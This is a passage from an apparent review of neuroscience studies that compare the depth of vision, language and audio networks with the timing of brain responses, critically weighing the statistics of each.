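All eight layers matched brain responses significantly, with peaks between about 100 and 160 ms. Across all eight layers, the rank correlation between a layer's depth and its peak latency was 0.35 (*p* = 0.0007). Deeper layers clearly peaked later among the last four layers, but the relationship was weak and slightly negative among the first four.

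The eight layers' peaks fall within 60 ms, so they are less than 9 ms apart on average, and the researchers had smoothed the MEG signal over 20 ms. Noise can easily swap the order of neighbouring layers' peaks when the gaps are this small. The result is good evidence for a coarse order, in which the last layers match later brain activity than the others do, but much weaker evidence that each of the eight layers matches the brain response at a different time.

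The same people also viewed the photographs in an fMRI scanner. Early layers matched areas at the back of the brain, where the cortex begins to process what the eyes see, and later layers matched areas further forward. These matches support the MEG result with a different kind of measurement, one that locates activity without relying on fast timing.

### The same network with different training

A stack of layers might produce an order simply because each layer transforms the output of the one before. Cichy and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison with four more networks of the same design. One was untrained, with random weights. Another learned to recognise 216 kinds of scene instead of objects. A third learned from the original object photographs with randomly assigned labels, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "teapot". The last learned to sort patches of smooth coloured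 noise into 1,000 arbitrary categories.

| Training | Correlation of layer depth with peak latency |
|---|---|
| Objects | 0.35 |
| Scenes | 0.44 |
| Objects with random labels | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Noise images | −0.04 (not significant) |
| None | −0.60 |

In the untrained network, deeper layers matched earlier brain activity. The layered design therefore does not by itself make deeper layers match later activity. Training moved the correlation from −0.60 to 0.35, so the trained network should be judged against −0.60 rather than zero.

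Training on random labels or on noise removed the reversed order without producing a positive one. Neither of these networks could recognise real objects or scenes better than chance, although both had trained for as many steps as the others. The positive order thus seems to depend on learning features useful for recognising things. It does not depend much on whether those things are objects or scenes, because the difference between the scene network and the object network was well within chance (*p* = 0.41).

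Training affected the order of the layers' timing more than the strength of the match. The untrained network's matrix also correlated significantly with the brain's, and all its layers contributed. When the researchers combined all the layers of each network, the object network matched the brain significantly better than the untrained one only from about 166 ms, after the matches for all eight of its layers had peaked. So at those peaks, the researchers could not show that the object network as a whole matched the brain better than the untrained one did. They suggest that random convolutional filters already respond to edges much as early visual areas do.

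Cichy and colleagues conclude that a network must train on real-world categorisation for the positive order to appear. Their five networks do not quite show this, because none learned from real photographs without labels. The experiment therefore could not separate the effect of learning categories from the effect of learning about natural images in general.

### DINOv3

Raugel and colleagues provided that missing case in 2025 with DINOv3, a network that learns from unlabeled images. DINOv3 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and represents each patch with a list of numbers called a token. Each layer updates each token using information from the others. An extra token, the class token, gathers information about the whole image. The largest version has 40 layers and 7 billion parameters, or learned numbers, and was trained on 1.7 billion images.

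The brain data were MEG recordings of four people who viewed 22,500 pictures. Using encoding models, Raugel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between layer order and response latency. A network's later layers can therefore correspond strongly to later brain responses even if the network never learned categories, which is a reason to narrow the conclusion from 2016. Natural images appear to matter more than labels for producing this order.

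The correlation is 0.96 in the paper's text but 0.84 in the caption of the corresponding plot, a value that also appears in the paper for a different correlation. The caption also describes the calculation differently, as if it started from the best layer at each moment instead of the best moment for each layer. Both values are strong positive correlations, so the discrepancy doesn't change the direction of the result.

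The layer–latency correlation can be strong even when the models predict brain responses weakly, because it depends on when each curve peaks and not on how high the peak is. The encoding models' predictions correlated with the measured MEG signals at only about 0.09, although this was significantly above chance for up to 3 seconds after the picture appeared.

Raugel and colleagues trained several versions of DINOv3 from scratch to find out what produces the order, and repeated the comparison at many points during training. At the start, the correlation was negative, so the deepest layers of the untrained network best predicted early responses. This agrees with the result for the untrained network in the 2016 study, which used a different network design, different participants and a different similarity measure. The correlation then rose to half its final value after about 0.7% of the training.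 The accuracy of the brain predictions reached half its final value after about 2%, and the match between layer order and the position of brain areas in fMRI did so after about 4%.

The network needed relatively little training to predict the first 200 ms of the brain response, but much more to predict activity after 1,500 ms. A network early in its training may therefore already have its layers in the right order but still predict the late response poorly.

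Larger versions had higher layer–latency correlations, but this trend was noisier than the one for prediction accuracy. The gains in accuracy were consistent but small. The average correlation between predicted and measured brain activity rose from 0.096 in a version with 21 million parameters to 0.107 in one about fifty times as large, with 1.1 billion. Size is also partly confounded with depth, because the smallest version has 12 layers and the 1.1-billion-parameter version has 32.

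To test the effect of image type, the researchers trained three copies of one 24-layer version, each on 10 million images of a different type: ordinary photographs, satellite images, or microscope images of cells. Training raised the layer–latency correlation in all three, and ordinary photographs raised it most. Raugel and colleagues suggest this is because the photographs resemble what human brains have learned from. But the photographs also resemble the pictures in the MEG experiment, and a network trained on cells may process a picture of a chair poorly. Testing with satellite images, on both people who rarely look at them and people who do so for a living, could help separate the two explanations.

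### Why 0.35 and 0.96 are not on the same scale

The rise from 0.35 to 0.96 does not necessarily show progress in network design, because the two figures measure different things. The most important difference may be whether the researchers averaged the brain data first.

Cichy and colleagues analysed each of the 15 participants separately, so their figure includes all the noise in the individual latencies. The figure for DINOv3 may come from curves averaged across participants. Its *p*-value is below 10⁻¹², far smaller than a test across four people could plausibly give, so the test almost certainly treats layers as the data points. Such a test can show that the order across layers is unlikely to be random, but not that the order would appear in other people. It also overstates the evidence, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and are not independent data points.

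Averaging can turn a weak order into a perfect one. In this invented example, three people's data give peak latencies in milliseconds for four layers:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Rank correlation with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 120 | 100 | 110 | 130 | 0.4 |
| Person B | 80 | 135 | 120 | 110 | 0.2 |
| Person C | 100 | 95 | 130 | 150 | 0.8 |
| Average latency | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 1.0 |

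The average of the three individual correlations is 0.47, which measures how well the order shows up in one person's data. The correlation is 1 for the averaged latencies, where most of the individual noise has cancelled out.

A simple formula gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Suppose that everyone's latencies increase steadily with depth, apart from random noise that is independent between people. If the correlation in one person is *r*, the correlation after averaging the latencies of *n* people is

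*rₙ* = 1 / √(1 + (1/*r*² − 1)/*n*)

With *r* = 0.35 and *n* = 15, the result is about 0.82. The true averaged figure for the 2016 network could well be lower, because the calculation assumes a steady increase and the network's first four layers did not follow the order. Still, 0.35 in individuals is compatible with a fairly strong order in the average.

Averaging probably explains only part of the gap. If 0.96 is a correlation for four people's averaged latencies, the same formula gives about 0.86 for one person, which is still much higher than 0.35. The rest of the gap could come partly from a real difference between the networks and partly from the brain data, because 22,500 pictures provide much more information about each person's response than 118 do.

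The calculations also differ. Cichy and colleagues used dissimilarity matrices, took the single highest point of each curve, and correlated ranks. Raugel and colleagues used encoding models, took the middle of the period in which a curve stays close to its maximum, and correlated the values themselves. The middle of a broad peak is more stable than its highest point, which reduces noise in the latencies and tends to raise the correlation. Researchers would have to run both networks through the same analysis on the same recordings to find out whether DINOv3's layer order matches the timing of brain responses more closely.

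### Eleven networks and 55 streets

Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, tested layer order in eleven networks, using the same analysis for each. They compared dissimilarity matrices, as in the 2016 study, using EEG recordings of people who viewed street scenes in Berlin and rated them for qualities such as safety and beauty. The main analysis covered 61 people and 55 scenes, and each person saw every scene nine times.

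Deeper layers matched later responses in nine of the eleven networks, and the average rank correlation was 0.66 (*p* = 0.002). The correlation was 1 in a large version of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. It was 0.98 in two other networks, a convolutional network trained on object photographs and a transformer called CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The two exceptions were versions of SigLIP, which also learns from images and captions. Their correlations were negative but not significant.

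Tan and Deng based these correlations on at most five layers from each network, and five layers fall into perfect order by chance one time in 120. The order in any single network is therefore modest evidence, and the agreement among nine networks matters more. But the networks are not fully independent, because they were all compared with the same EEG responses to the same 55 scenes, and several have similar designs or training data. An oddity in the recordings could push many of the correlations in the same direction.

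The exceptions are hard to interpret. Learning from captions cannot be the whole reason, since CLIP also learns from captions and its layer order was nearly perfect. SigLIP also matched the brain more weakly than most other networks, and a low, flat similarity curve gives an unreliable latency. With five layers or fewer, a couple of badly measured latencies can reverse the sign. The results for SigLIP could reflect a real difference in how it processes images, but noise is at least as good an explanation.

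Tan and Deng also defined latency in a way that mixes timing with duration. They took the part of each curve above half its maximum, from 100 ms onward, and calculated its centre of mass, which is the average time weighted by the curve's height. If two layers both peak at 180 ms, but one curve falls quickly and the other stays high until 400 ms, the second layer gets a later latency. This measure is less sensitive to noise than the time of the peak, but a positive correlation could mean that deeper layers match the brain for longer, rather than that they start to match it later.

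Matches between layers and the late part of the response may partly reflect where people looked, because each scene stayed on the screen for 3 seconds. Tan and Deng estimate that horizontal eye movements had begun in a quarter to a half of trials by 500 ms. The marker in the recordings also came about 60 ms before the picture, so a reported latency of 200 ms is really about 140 ms. This shift is the same for all layers, so it cannot change their order.

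The street-scene study also shows that a network with a good layer order can still match brain responses weakly. Tan and Deng compared each network with a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest score a model could reach given how much people's responses differ. They calculated it by correlating each person's dissimilarity matrix with the average of everyone else's, which gave 0.193. The best network, a medium-sized DINOv2, scored 0.098, or 51% of the ceiling. The large DINOv2 had a perfect layer order but reached only 30%. A simple calculation of edge strength at different angles and positions, with no learning, reached 36%.

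A larger network did not match the brain better in this study, whereas larger versions of DINOv3 did. The methods may explain the difference, because only the encoding models used for DINOv3 could give more weight to the useful part of a large network's activity. Tan and Deng also had only two pairs of networks that differed mainly in size, so their result is weak evidence about size in general.

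### Early layers can match best at every moment

A positive layer–latency correlation does not mean that late layers replace early ones as the best match to the brain as the response unfolds. Suppose an early layer's similarity to the brain is 0.6 at 100 ms and 0.5 at 200 ms, while a late layer's is 0.2 and 0.3. The early layer peaks first, so the correlation is positive, but the early layer is the better match at both times.

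Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, compared six convolutional networks and two transformers with EEG from ten people and found that an early or fairly early layer matched best in every network. The best matches fell between 60 and 150 ms after the picture appeared. For each layer, they fitted an encoding model to the responses to 16,540 pictures and tested its predictions on 200 other pictures, each of which the participants had seen 80 times. In AlexNet, the design that the 2016 study used, the best layer was the output of the second convolutional stage, with a correlation of 0.654.

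These correlations are much higher than DINOv3's 0.09, but the difference is weak evidence about the networks. Baghel and colleagues averaged many presentations of each test picture, which removes most of the noise, and used only the 17 electrodes over the back of the head, where responses to pictures are strongest.

In the convolutional networks, the match became weaker in deeper layers. It weakened less in the transformers, especially after 200 ms. Baghel and colleagues suggest two reasons. Convolutional networks gradually shrink the grid of positions and so lose spatial detail, whereas a transformer keeps a token for every patch up to the last layer. Networks trained to sort images into fixed categories may also discard details that the categories do not require.

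Their own controls support the first explanation. MoCo, a convolutional network trained without labels, had nearly the same overall accuracy as a network of the same design trained on categories (0.673 and 0.670), and its match also declined with depth. The recordings may still contribute to the decline, because EEG from the back of the head mostly captures activity in visual areas near the surface and so may give late layers less to match.

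A network layer named after a brain area does not necessarily match brain activity best when that area would be expected to respond. The convolutional network CORnet-S allows a particularly direct test because its designers modelled it on the brain, and its four main stages are named after successive visual areas: V1, V2, V4 and IT. The IT stage would be expected to match late activity well, but in the EEG comparison the V2 stage matched best and the IT stage was clearly weaker. An MEG comparison with a CORnet network also failed to separate the stages in time, as the matches for three layers all peaked at around 100 ms.

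The result for a transformer also depends on which tokens the researchers use. When Baghel and colleagues used only the class token, DINOv2 reached a correlation of 0.448, with its best match at the third of its 12 layers. When they added all the patch tokens, the correlation rose to 0.660 and the best match moved to the second layer. Tan and Deng used only the class token for the inner layers of their transformers, so the layer order they report applies to that token and might change if they included the patch tokens.

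The choice of tokens may also help explain why Xiao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models See in Line with Human Vision?*, found the best match in the middle of the network. They studied 32 open models, most of which combine a vision network with a language model to answer questions about pictures. Layers 8 to 16 best matched EEG from the dataset that Baghel and colleagues used, between 100 and 300 ms after the picture appeared. They averaged all of a picture's tokens into one list of numbers, which discards most of the information about where things are. When Baghel and colleagues averaged CLIP's patches, the best match moved from the second layer to the fourth.

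Xiao and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that the models process images in stages similar to the brain's, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. They cut the EEG into 100 ms windows, so the range from 100 to 300 ms covers only two windows, and all eight peaks in the 2016 study would fall into the first. Layer numbers are also hard to compare across models, since layer 12 is halfway through a 24-layer network but a quarter of the way through a 48-layer one. A best match in the middle layers at intermediate times is consistent with a shared order, but confirming that order would also require early layers to peak earlier and late layers to peak later.

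### Training gradients match the brain without an order

All of these comparisons use the activations that a network computes from its input to its output. During training, a network also computes gradients, working from output back to input. Gradients indicate how a small change in each activation or weight would affect the network's error.

Suppose a network's last layer outputs 3 when the target is 5, and the error is the squared difference, which is 4. The gradient at the output is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, so a tiny increase in the output would reduce the error by about four times that amount. If the last layer doubles the output of the layer before, the gradient at that earlier layer is −4 × 2 = −8. The earlier layer's gradient depends on the later layer's, so the calculation, called backpropagation, has to start at the end of the network and work backward.

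Researchers have long debated whether the brain learns through something like backpropagation. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) reasoned that, if it does, brain activity should contain signals that resemble gradients. These signals should appear after the forward activity, with the gradients of the deepest layers first and those of the earliest layers last.

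The researchers tested this mainly with a small, 12-layer version of DINOv3. During training, a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher", a slowly updated copy of the student, and the error is the mismatch between their outputs. For each picture, the researchers computed the activations and gradients at every layer and used each set in an encoding model of the MEG recordings from the earlier DINOv3 study.

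As before, the activations of all 12 layers predicted the MEG signal with about the same accuracy, a correlation of 0.079, and those of deeper layers peaked later. The gradients also predicted the signal, but those of all 12 layers peaked at the same time, when the activations of the last layer peaked. The gradients of later layers gave better predictions than those of earlier layers. There was no sign of the backward sequence that backpropagation would produce.

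Raugel and colleagues tested whether gradients predict brain activity only because they share information with the activations. They compared an encoding model that used both with one that used activations alone, keeping the number of inputs equal at 300. Adding gradients improved predictions across the eight vision networks tested, especially between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the picture appeared. This suggests that gradients contain some additional information about the brain response. It does not show that the brain computes gradients, because a gradient also reflects how unusual or difficult a picture is for the network, and people may respond to the same property.

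The order of the activations is probably not an automatic product of the analysis. If encoding models and MEG recordings always arranged a network's layers in sequence, the gradients should have shown a sequence too, but they did not. This check has limits, because the researchers had to compress the gradients far more heavily than the activations, from about 4 million numbers to 800 before any further reduction. They report that their results held up when they varied the amount of compression, but random compression this heavy could still blur differences between layers. The MEG data also had only one sample every 33 ms, so the gradients could peak one after another at shorter intervals and still appear to peak together.

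## Image decoders and language models matched to later brain responses

The vision networks described so far pass information in one direction, from the picture to the output. The visual system also has feedback connections, and researchers often link them to responses after about 200 ms. The gradient study found no backward sequence in a network's training signals. In *Reconstructing feedback representations in the ventral visual pathway*, Al-Tahan and Mohsenzadeh (2021) had earlier found something closer to one, using a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. Other researchers have matched the layers of language models to brain responses that peak as late as 400 ms after a word begins.

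### A network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it

The network is an autoencoder. Its encoder reduces a picture to a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and its decoder produces an approximation of the picture from the code alone. Al-Tahan and Mohsenzadeh gave each part six layers. The encoder's layers run from E1, next to the original picture, to E6, next to the code. The decoder's layers run from D1, next to the code, to D6, which outputs the rebuilt picture.

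Training penalised differences between the original and the rebuilt picture. It also used a discriminator, as WaveGAN does, but applied it to the latent codes instead of the finished output. The discriminator learned to tell the encoder's codes from random numbers drawn from a bell curve, while the encoder learned to make the two hard to distinguish. This spreads the codes out, so that even a random code should decode to something that looks like a picture. The training set had 1.98 million pictures, split equally among faces, animals, objects and scenes. On 156 new pictures, the average error per pixel was 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.62 between randomly paired pictures.

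Al-Tahan and Mohsenzadeh treat the decoder as a model of feedback because it starts from a compact summary and adds detail layer by layer. Feedback connections in the visual system similarly lead from areas that distinguish categories, such as faces and scenes, to areas that respond to edges and fine detail. If the brain's feedback rebuilds detail as the decoder does, D1 should match brain activity first and D6 last. The network itself contains no feedback, since the decoder sends nothing to the encoder and every layer runs once.

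The brain data were MEG recordings of 15 people who saw each of the 156 pictures 25 times, for half a second each time. Al-Tahan and Mohsenzadeh compared dissimilarity matrices, as in the 2016 vision study, and found three patterns:

- In the encoder, deeper layers matched later brain activity, with a rank correlation of 0.78.
- In the decoder, the peaks moved from 151 ms at D1 to 204 ms at D6, with a correlation of 0.84.
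- The similarity curves of E1 to E5 also had a second, later peak. These second peaks ran in reverse order (−0.57), so the layers closest to the picture tended to peak last.

Al-Tahan and Mohsenzadeh interpret this as a forward sweep that extracts categories, followed by a return sweep that restores detail. They report *p*-values far below 0.0001 for all three correlations. Even a perfect order of six layers arises by chance one time in 720, so the tests must also count people or resampled data as data points.

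### The encoder's first layer resembles the decoder's last

A layer's similarity curve, including the time at which it best matches the brain, depends only on the layer's dissimilarity matrix, not on its position in the network. This is a problem for the feedback interpretation because E1 and D6 have very similar matrices. We would expect this, since E1 is next to the input picture, D6 is next to the output picture, and the two pictures are nearly the same. E6 and D1, on either side of the code, also have similar matrices. Al-Tahan and Mohsenzadeh report that the curves within each pair follow a similar course over time.

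A late match with D6 is therefore weak evidence that the brain is rebuilding anything. It suggests that brain activity at around 204 ms distinguishes pictures partly by their low-level appearance. Feedback could cause this, but so could early visual areas that stay active while the picture is on the screen. The encoder's second peaks also come in reverse order, even though the encoder rebuilds nothing, so finding a backward sequence in these recordings doesn't require a decoder.

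The middle layers provide better evidence. E3 and D4, for example, are about equally far from a picture, but their matrices and curves differ. The middle decoder layers peak between the first and second peaks of their encoder counterparts, so they may capture something about the brain response at that time that the encoder misses. The fMRI results also support this. Early visual cortex matched the decoder better than the encoder, while a later area that distinguishes categories matched the encoder better. Detailed feedback to early areas would produce this pattern, although fMRI is too slow to show whether the matching activity came early or late in the response.

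Two control networks show that the order depends on training. In an untrained version, deeper encoder layers matched earlier brain activity (−0.79), as in the untrained networks of the other vision studies, and the decoder didn't significantly match the MEG recordings. In fMRI, however, most of the untrained decoder's layers matched early visual cortex, so the decoder's resemblance to that area doesn't depend entirely on training. The other control learned to rebuild pictures without a discriminator. Its encoder also tended towards the reverse order (−0.53, not significant), and its decoder layers all peaked at about the same time.

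Al-Tahan and Mohsenzadeh conclude that training against a discriminator is crucial. But the result also counts against the simplest version of their hypothesis, because the second control rebuilt pictures too and showed no backward sequence. Category labels could also explain the result. The discriminator received a label identifying each picture as a face, animal, object or scene, so removing the discriminator also removed the labels. The 156 test pictures came from the same four categories, so the order could depend on category information in the latent code. Training a network with a discriminator but no labels would help separate the two explanations.

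### Depth in a language model

Large language models learn to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. Most are transformers, like DINOv3, but their tokens are words or pieces of words instead of image patches. Each layer updates a token using only the tokens before it, and the model predicts the next word from the last layer. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers, each of which represents every token as a list of 1,600 numbers.

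A language model has two sequences, the words of the text and the layers. Researchers can assign times to the words because they know when each one begins in a recording, but they can't do this for the layers. GPT-2 XL computes all 48 layers for the word "horse" whether a narrator takes 200 ms or 600 ms to say it. If the text already exists, the model can also process hundreds of words at once. In a language model, as in a vision network, depth therefore gives the order of processing but not its duration.

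### One regression for each electrode, layer and delay

In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 XL with ECoG recordings from nine people with epilepsy. Doctors had implanted the electrodes to plan treatment. The participants listened to a 30-minute podcast story of about 5,000 words. Seven of them had electrodes in the four areas that the researchers analysed. Three are in the temporal lobe: the middle superior temporal gyrus, near the auditory cortex; the anterior superior temporal gyrus, further forward; and the temporal pole, at the front tip. The fourth is the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area, a region long associated with language.

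The researchers kept only electrodes whose activity they could predict from simple word vectors. These vectors do not depend on context and have no layers, so the choice of electrodes did not favour GPT-2 XL.

They then gave the story's transcript to the model, took each word's 1,600 numbers at every layer, and compressed them to 50. Each linear regression used these 50 numbers to predict the strength of fast activity (70 to 200 Hz) at one electrode and one delay from the start of the word. Activity in this range closely follows the firing of nearby neurons. The delays ran from 2 seconds before the word's start to 2 seconds after it, in steps of 25 ms. With 161 delays and 48 layers, the researchers fitted 7,728 regressions per electrode and tested each one on held-out words. They averaged the scores across each area's electrodes before calculating the layer–latency correlation.

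Goldstein and colleagues took the activations for each word from the position just before it, because listeners don't know a word before they hear it. At that position, the model has received only the preceding words and is predicting the next one. The researchers separately analysed 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had ranked as the most likely next word and 1,808 that were not among its top five predictions.

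| Area | Electrodes | Predicted words | Unpredicted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

The values are correlations between layer and latency; the −0.24 is a rank correlation and the others are ordinary ones. For predicted words, deeper layers matched later activity in three of the four areas. The exception was the area near the auditory cortex, which probably deals more with speech sounds than with whole words, and GPT-2 XL receives no sound. Results were similar with Llama 2, a newer model with 32 layers. The effect of layer on latency was still significant in a statistical model that allowed for differences between electrodes and between participants, so the order is unlikely to come from averaging alone.

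The peaks spread over the widest range in the temporal pole, from about 100 ms before the word (layer 1) to about 400 ms after it (layer 48), or roughly 11 ms per layer. The same 48 layers covered a significantly narrower range in the anterior superior temporal gyrus, so the time per layer differs between brain areas. Goldstein and colleagues take the wider range as a sign that areas further along the language pathway combine information over longer periods. They suggest that some peaks come before the word because the brain may be anticipating it or may still be responding to the previous one.

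The sequence appears over time within single areas, as well as between areas. Two neighbouring subregions of the inferior frontal gyrus had almost the same average peak time, 155 and 152 ms. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a language area may work more like a recurrent network, which reuses one circuit for successive steps, than like a stack of separate layers. This is speculative, but it would explain how 48 layers could match a sequence in one small patch of cortex.

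### From the previous word to the next one

A much simpler process could produce the same order. At the position just before a word, the early layers may mostly represent the previous word, while the late layers represent the word the model predicts. The brain also responds to the previous word first. Early layers would then match earlier brain activity than late layers do, even if the brain and the model shared no intermediate steps.

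Goldstein and colleagues tested this by replacing the 46 layers between the first and the last with blends of those two. A blend near the start might be 90% first layer and 10% last layer, and one near the end the reverse. They repeated the analysis with 10,000 sets of blends, and the real layers followed the order of the brain response significantly more closely than the blends did (*p* < 0.01). This is good evidence against an even shift from one word to the next, but the shift could still be uneven, for instance with most of the change happening within a few middle layers.

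The unpredicted words provide another test because the late layers hold a wrong guess for them, so a shift from the previous word to the current one cannot be complete. The correlation in the inferior frontal gyrus fell only from 0.85 to 0.81, which is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation. In the anterior superior temporal gyrus it fell from 0.92 to 0.09, as the simple explanation predicts. The temporal pole was in between, but it had only six electrodes. The case for a shared sequence is therefore strongest in the inferior frontal gyrus, even though two other areas had higher correlations for predicted words. The test does not completely rule out the simple explanation, because a wrong guess may still resemble the right word in grammar or meaning.

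### Overlap between layers and a comparison with linguistic features

Layer 22 predicted activity in the inferior frontal gyrus best, and other layers might match the brain only because they resemble layer 22. To check this, Goldstein and colleagues took each word's vector at a given layer and subtracted the part that pointed in the same direction as the word's vector at layer 22. The peaks stayed in the same order, and the researchers conclude that each layer contributes information of its own.

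The test is too weak for that conclusion. Suppose layer 22 represents a word as (3, 0), and a later layer moves the same value to the second position, giving (0, 3). The two vectors are at right angles, so the procedure subtracts nothing, although the later layer contains the same information. A stricter test would use regression to remove everything in a layer that can be predicted from layer 22.

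Goldstein and colleagues also compared the language models with a more traditional description of language, which has separate levels for speech sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning. They represented each level with a list of numbers. The list for speech sounds recorded 33 yes-or-no features, such as whether a consonant is voiced. The list for grammar recorded the part of speech of the word and of related words in the sentence. The list for meaning came from a small language-processing program trained to recognise names of people, places and other things. These lists predicted brain activity, but less accurately than the language models did, and the order of the levels did not significantly match the timing of the response.

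The difference in accuracy is informative, but the lack of order is not, because there are only four levels, which would fall into perfect order by chance one time in 24. If the test used the levels as data points, even a nearly perfect order would not have reached significance. GPT-2 XL, by contrast, had 48 layers. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of encoding the four levels might do better, and they have published the recordings so that others can try.

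### Model size and context

In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order appears in language models generally. They compared 22 models with MEG recordings of three people who each listened to 10 hours of audiobooks, or about 270,000 words. Their regression predicted a layer's activations from the brain signal, the reverse of an encoding model. They used nine layers from each model, evenly spaced between 10% and 90% of its depth, and defined latency as in the DINOv3 study.

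The researchers' main result is a correlation of 0.99 for a group of nine models. They averaged the latencies across models before calculating it, which cancels noise and raises the correlation, as averaging across people does. The models' own correlations average less than that. GPT-2 XL scored 0.85, so the average could be at most 0.983 even if the other eight were perfect. The order is still strong in single models, since 0.85 was the lowest score of the nine.

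Two of the nine models, Mamba and RecurrentGemma, are not standard transformers. They carry a running summary of the text forward instead of relying only on looking back at earlier words, which is probably closer to what a listener does. Their layers also followed the order of the brain response. Untrained versions of the models did not follow this order and matched brain activity very poorly.

To isolate the effect of model size, Raugel and colleagues used Pythia, a family of eight models trained in the same way on the same data. The layer–latency correlation rose from 0.44 in the smallest model (14 million parameters) to 0.96 in the largest (12 billion). The gains levelled off among the largest models, and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama did little better than a 3-billion-parameter one.

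Context had a similar effect. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model received each word without any preceding text, the correlation was 0.19. With 1,000 words of context, it was 0.93, and most of the improvement came within the first 50 words. One likely reason is that deeper layers combine a word with what came before it. Without earlier words, they may add little to what the early layers already contain.

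The low scores are imprecise because each is calculated from nine layers. Even if the layers were independent, which they are not, a 95% confidence interval around the smallest Pythia model's score of 0.44 would run from about −0.3 to 0.85, so that model might have a fairly strong order or none. The trend across all eight models is better evidence, with a correlation of 0.87 between the score and the logarithm of model size. Raugel and colleagues also caution that size and context may affect the order indirectly, for example through how well a model predicts language. They found that as context grew, more accurate next-word predictions were associated with a stronger order, but they found no significant association across the Pythia models.

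The order did not depend much on how predictable the words were. The correlation was 0.92 for the most expected quarter of words and 0.83 for the most surprising quarter, and the researchers found no significant effect of predictability on the layers' latencies. This agrees with the ECoG result for the inferior frontal gyrus. It does not contradict the collapse in the anterior superior temporal gyrus, because each MEG sensor picks up signals from many areas.

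The order was much weaker in BERT and RoBERTa, which interpret each word using the words on both sides of it, and was also weak in Wav2vec 2.0, a speech model that likewise uses later input. All three matched brain activity about as strongly as the other models, but their layer–latency correlations were not significant. A listener has not yet heard the words that follow, so a model that uses them may build its interpretation in a different order. But these models are also older and smaller than most of the others, and the Pythia results show that small size alone can weaken the order.

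### The best layer shifts with size, but the best delay does not

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, compared models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters using ECoG recordings of people listening to the same podcast. Larger models generally predicted brain activity better, up to about 7 billion parameters, and the layer that predicted it best came relatively earlier in larger models.

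The shift is clearest in GPT-Neo, a family of four models trained on the same text. The smallest has 12 layers and matched the brain best about three-quarters of the way through, at around the ninth layer. The largest has about 44 layers, and for most electrodes its best match fell in the first quarter, within roughly the first 11. Counted from the input, the best layers are therefore not far apart. Hong and colleagues suggest that large models need no more layers than small ones to build a general representation of the text. The extra layers may specialise in predicting the next word, or the model may make little use of them.

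The delay that gave the best match did not vary significantly with model size. For the smallest GPT-Neo model, the best match near the auditory cortex came about 25 ms before the start of the word. It came 225 ms after the start in the anterior superior temporal gyrus, and about 350 ms after it in the temporal pole and the inferior frontal gyrus. The largest model showed a similar pattern.

A given percentage of a model's depth therefore does not correspond to a fixed time in the brain. A layer a quarter of the way through the largest GPT-Neo model may correspond to a layer three-quarters of the way through the smallest. This complicates comparisons that sample every model at the same percentages, as the MEG study of 22 models did. Hong and colleagues looked for the best-matching layer and did not test whether deeper layers peak later, so their result does not contradict the layer–latency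 correlations.

The strength of the match may depend little on successive steps of processing. Each transformer layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so later layers keep much of the information in earlier ones. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) suggests that a model's ability to predict brain activity may depend largely on this preserved information. That would help explain why all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL predicted activity in the inferior frontal gyrus. It would not explain the order of the peaks, because information that is the same in every layer would produce the same latency in each. The order must come from whatever changes with depth, which could be a small part of each layer's activity.

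### Audio models and EEG

Audio language models process the sound itself, unlike text models, which receive a transcript and so skip the first stages of listening. In *Do Models Hear Like Us?*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 audio language models with two sets of EEG recordings, one from 49 people who listened to the first chapter of *Alice in Wonderland* and one from 19 people who listened to other natural speech.

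The tokens in these models follow the sound from start to end, so the models have signal time as well as layer order. Yang and colleagues spaced the tokens evenly over each sentence. If a 4-second sentence has 100 tokens, each one covers 40 ms, and the eleventh starts at 400 ms. For each sentence, they built dissimilarity matrices that compare moments within the sentence, whereas the vision studies compared pictures. They calculated the match between model and brain separately for each quarter of the first second.

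The match was strongest between 250 and 500 ms after the start of the sentence. Yang and colleagues connect this to the N400, a brain response that peaks around 400 ms after the start of a word and is associated with processing its meaning. But each word has its own N400. If the second word of a sentence starts at 300 ms, its N400 peaks at about 700 ms, when the match was weaker. The strong early match could just as well reflect a general response to the start of speech.

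The analysis also compares the EEG at each moment with the model's response to the sound at that same moment, so the peak shows which part of the sentence matched best, not how long the brain took to respond. The periods are short, too, because at 40 ms per token, 250 ms contains about six tokens, which make only 15 pairs. Measuring time from the start of each word and testing a range of delays, as the podcast studies did, would properly test whether deeper layers of audio models match later responses.

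Yang and colleagues used eight measures of similarity, and the choice of measure affected which layer and which model ranked best. GLM-4-Voice had the highest rank correlation between its dissimilarity matrices and the brain's in both datasets. It ranked second to last in one dataset and last in the other on distance correlation, which also detects nonlinear relationships. The larger of two Ultravox models had the highest distance correlation and the lowest rank correlation in both datasets.

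## Where the timing of brains and networks differs

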